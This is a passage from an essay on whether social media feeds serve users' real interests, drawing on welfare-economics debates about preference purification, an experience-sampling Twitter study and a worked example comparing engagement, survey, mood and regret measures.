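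Other economists go further and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that these economists picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, but never explain how that agent thinks or why its wishes should count as the person's own.

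Infante and colleagues discuss a field experiment in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to choose something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. Infante and colleagues agree that the time of day is a poor reason for choosing a different snack for next week, but the inconsistency doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar is the right choice. They contrast this with energy tariffs, where paying more than another supplier charges for the same electricity is a mistake regardless of the customer's mood.

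Some feed problems are like the tariff example. If a recipe can be shown in one video or spread across twenty, most people would be better off with one. The choice between car-park clips and a documentary is more like the snack example. Removing the inconsistency would give the nurse settled preferences, but it wouldn't determine what those preferences should be.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends behavioural welfare economics against this objection by arguing that purified preferences need only be coherent, which doesn't require an inner agent with its own way of reasoning. That answers the psychological objection, but a coherent liking for Mars bars would pass the same test. Thoma (2020), by contrast, considers Sugden's critique of the field's common approach powerful. Bernheim and Rangel's framework is less vulnerable to that critique because it doesn't claim to recover hidden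 preferences. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) also answers Sugden and points to limitations in his alternative.

In a defence of his book *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden maintains that people's opportunity to choose should come before judgements about their welfare. A platform that followed this approach would offer several feeds and make it easy to switch. It would not have to decide which of a user's conflicting selves is the true one, but somebody would still have to choose the default feed, and many people would never change it.

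Sugden (2016) also examines the claim that nudges, which steer people without restricting their options, make them better off "as judged by themselves". He finds that the phrase can be read broadly, which does little to answer the charge of paternalism, or in a more meaningful way that applies to far fewer cases. Critics of feeds face a similar choice, because their case is strongest for users who already say they have a problem and want help with it, and much weaker for those who would merely agree, if asked, that documentaries are good for people.

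### How people feel at the time

Researchers could measure how people feel instead of using clicks or opinions, but feelings are an imperfect standard too. Infante and colleagues point out that when people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, they give more weight to whatever they are thinking about. A survey that has just asked about social media could make the topic seem more important than it is. Asking how people felt in the last half hour reduces this problem because they have less to remember and sum up.

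In *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht (2024) sent 252 American Twitter users five short surveys a day for a week in 2021. Participants completed 6,218 surveys, which asked whether they had used Twitter in the past 30 minutes and what they had felt. The researchers compared each person's answers with that person's own average, which removes stable differences between people, and controlled for answers to the previous survey.

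| | Change when a person had used Twitter (SD) |
| --- | --- |
| Well-being (positive minus negative feelings) | −0.10 |
| Sense of belonging | 0.11 |
| Outrage | 0.19 |
| Boredom | 0.22 |

Talking to someone in person was associated with a 0.15 SD rise in well-being, so the drop associated with Twitter was about two-thirds as large.

The study can't show that Twitter caused the drop in well-being. The questions about use and feelings covered the same half hour, so a bored or unhappy person may have opened the app for relief. One result suggests that this happened. Well-being was 0.25 SD lower when people said they were using Twitter to distract themselves from stress, and the stress presumably came first. The association also varied a lot between participants. Many felt better when they had used Twitter, and age, gender and personality didn't explain the differences.

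Scrolling through the Twitter feed was associated with slightly lower well-being (by 0.08 SD), while replying to others was associated with a stronger sense of belonging (by 0.23 SD). Epstein and colleagues, however, found that replies fit people's values worst of any form of engagement. Both results could be true, because people can enjoy the company of allies while arguing with a post they object to. If so, a platform that showed fewer posts likely to attract replies might bring feeds closer to people's values but leave some users lonelier.

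Mood is also an incomplete measure of welfare. News of a hospital closure may upset someone and still be worth having if it affects where she goes for treatment. A platform that ranked by predicted mood would probably hide it. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked about Twitter use in general rather than particular posts, so their results can't show which posts to rank lower.

### One post, measured four ways

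Suppose the cyclist who writes careful rebuttals sees another of the columnist's jibes, which mentions halfway down that the council will vote next week on removing the cycle lane she takes to work. She spends ten minutes on a reply, then says in a survey that she doesn't want more posts like this one. Half an hour later she is still angry. The following week she speaks at the council meeting, and when a researcher asks whether she regrets the time she spent on the post, she says she is glad she saw it.

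| Measure | Her response | What a ranker would do if it followed this measure alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | A long reply | Show her more posts that provoke her into replying |
| Survey answer | Wants no more like it | Show her less from the columnist, and perhaps less about cycle lanes |
| Mood | Angry | Show her fewer upsetting posts of any kind, including plain news of the vote |
| Later regret | None | Keep showing her posts like this one |

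Her "no" is consistent with her lack of regret, because she disliked the mockery but needed the news. The survey question covered the whole post, so she couldn't accept one part and reject the other. If the platform had asked what she disliked about it, it could have shown her a local reporter's account of the vote instead of the columnist's. It would still have had to decide whether a warning about her cycle lane was worth an hour of anger, and she might have answered that differently before and after the meeting.
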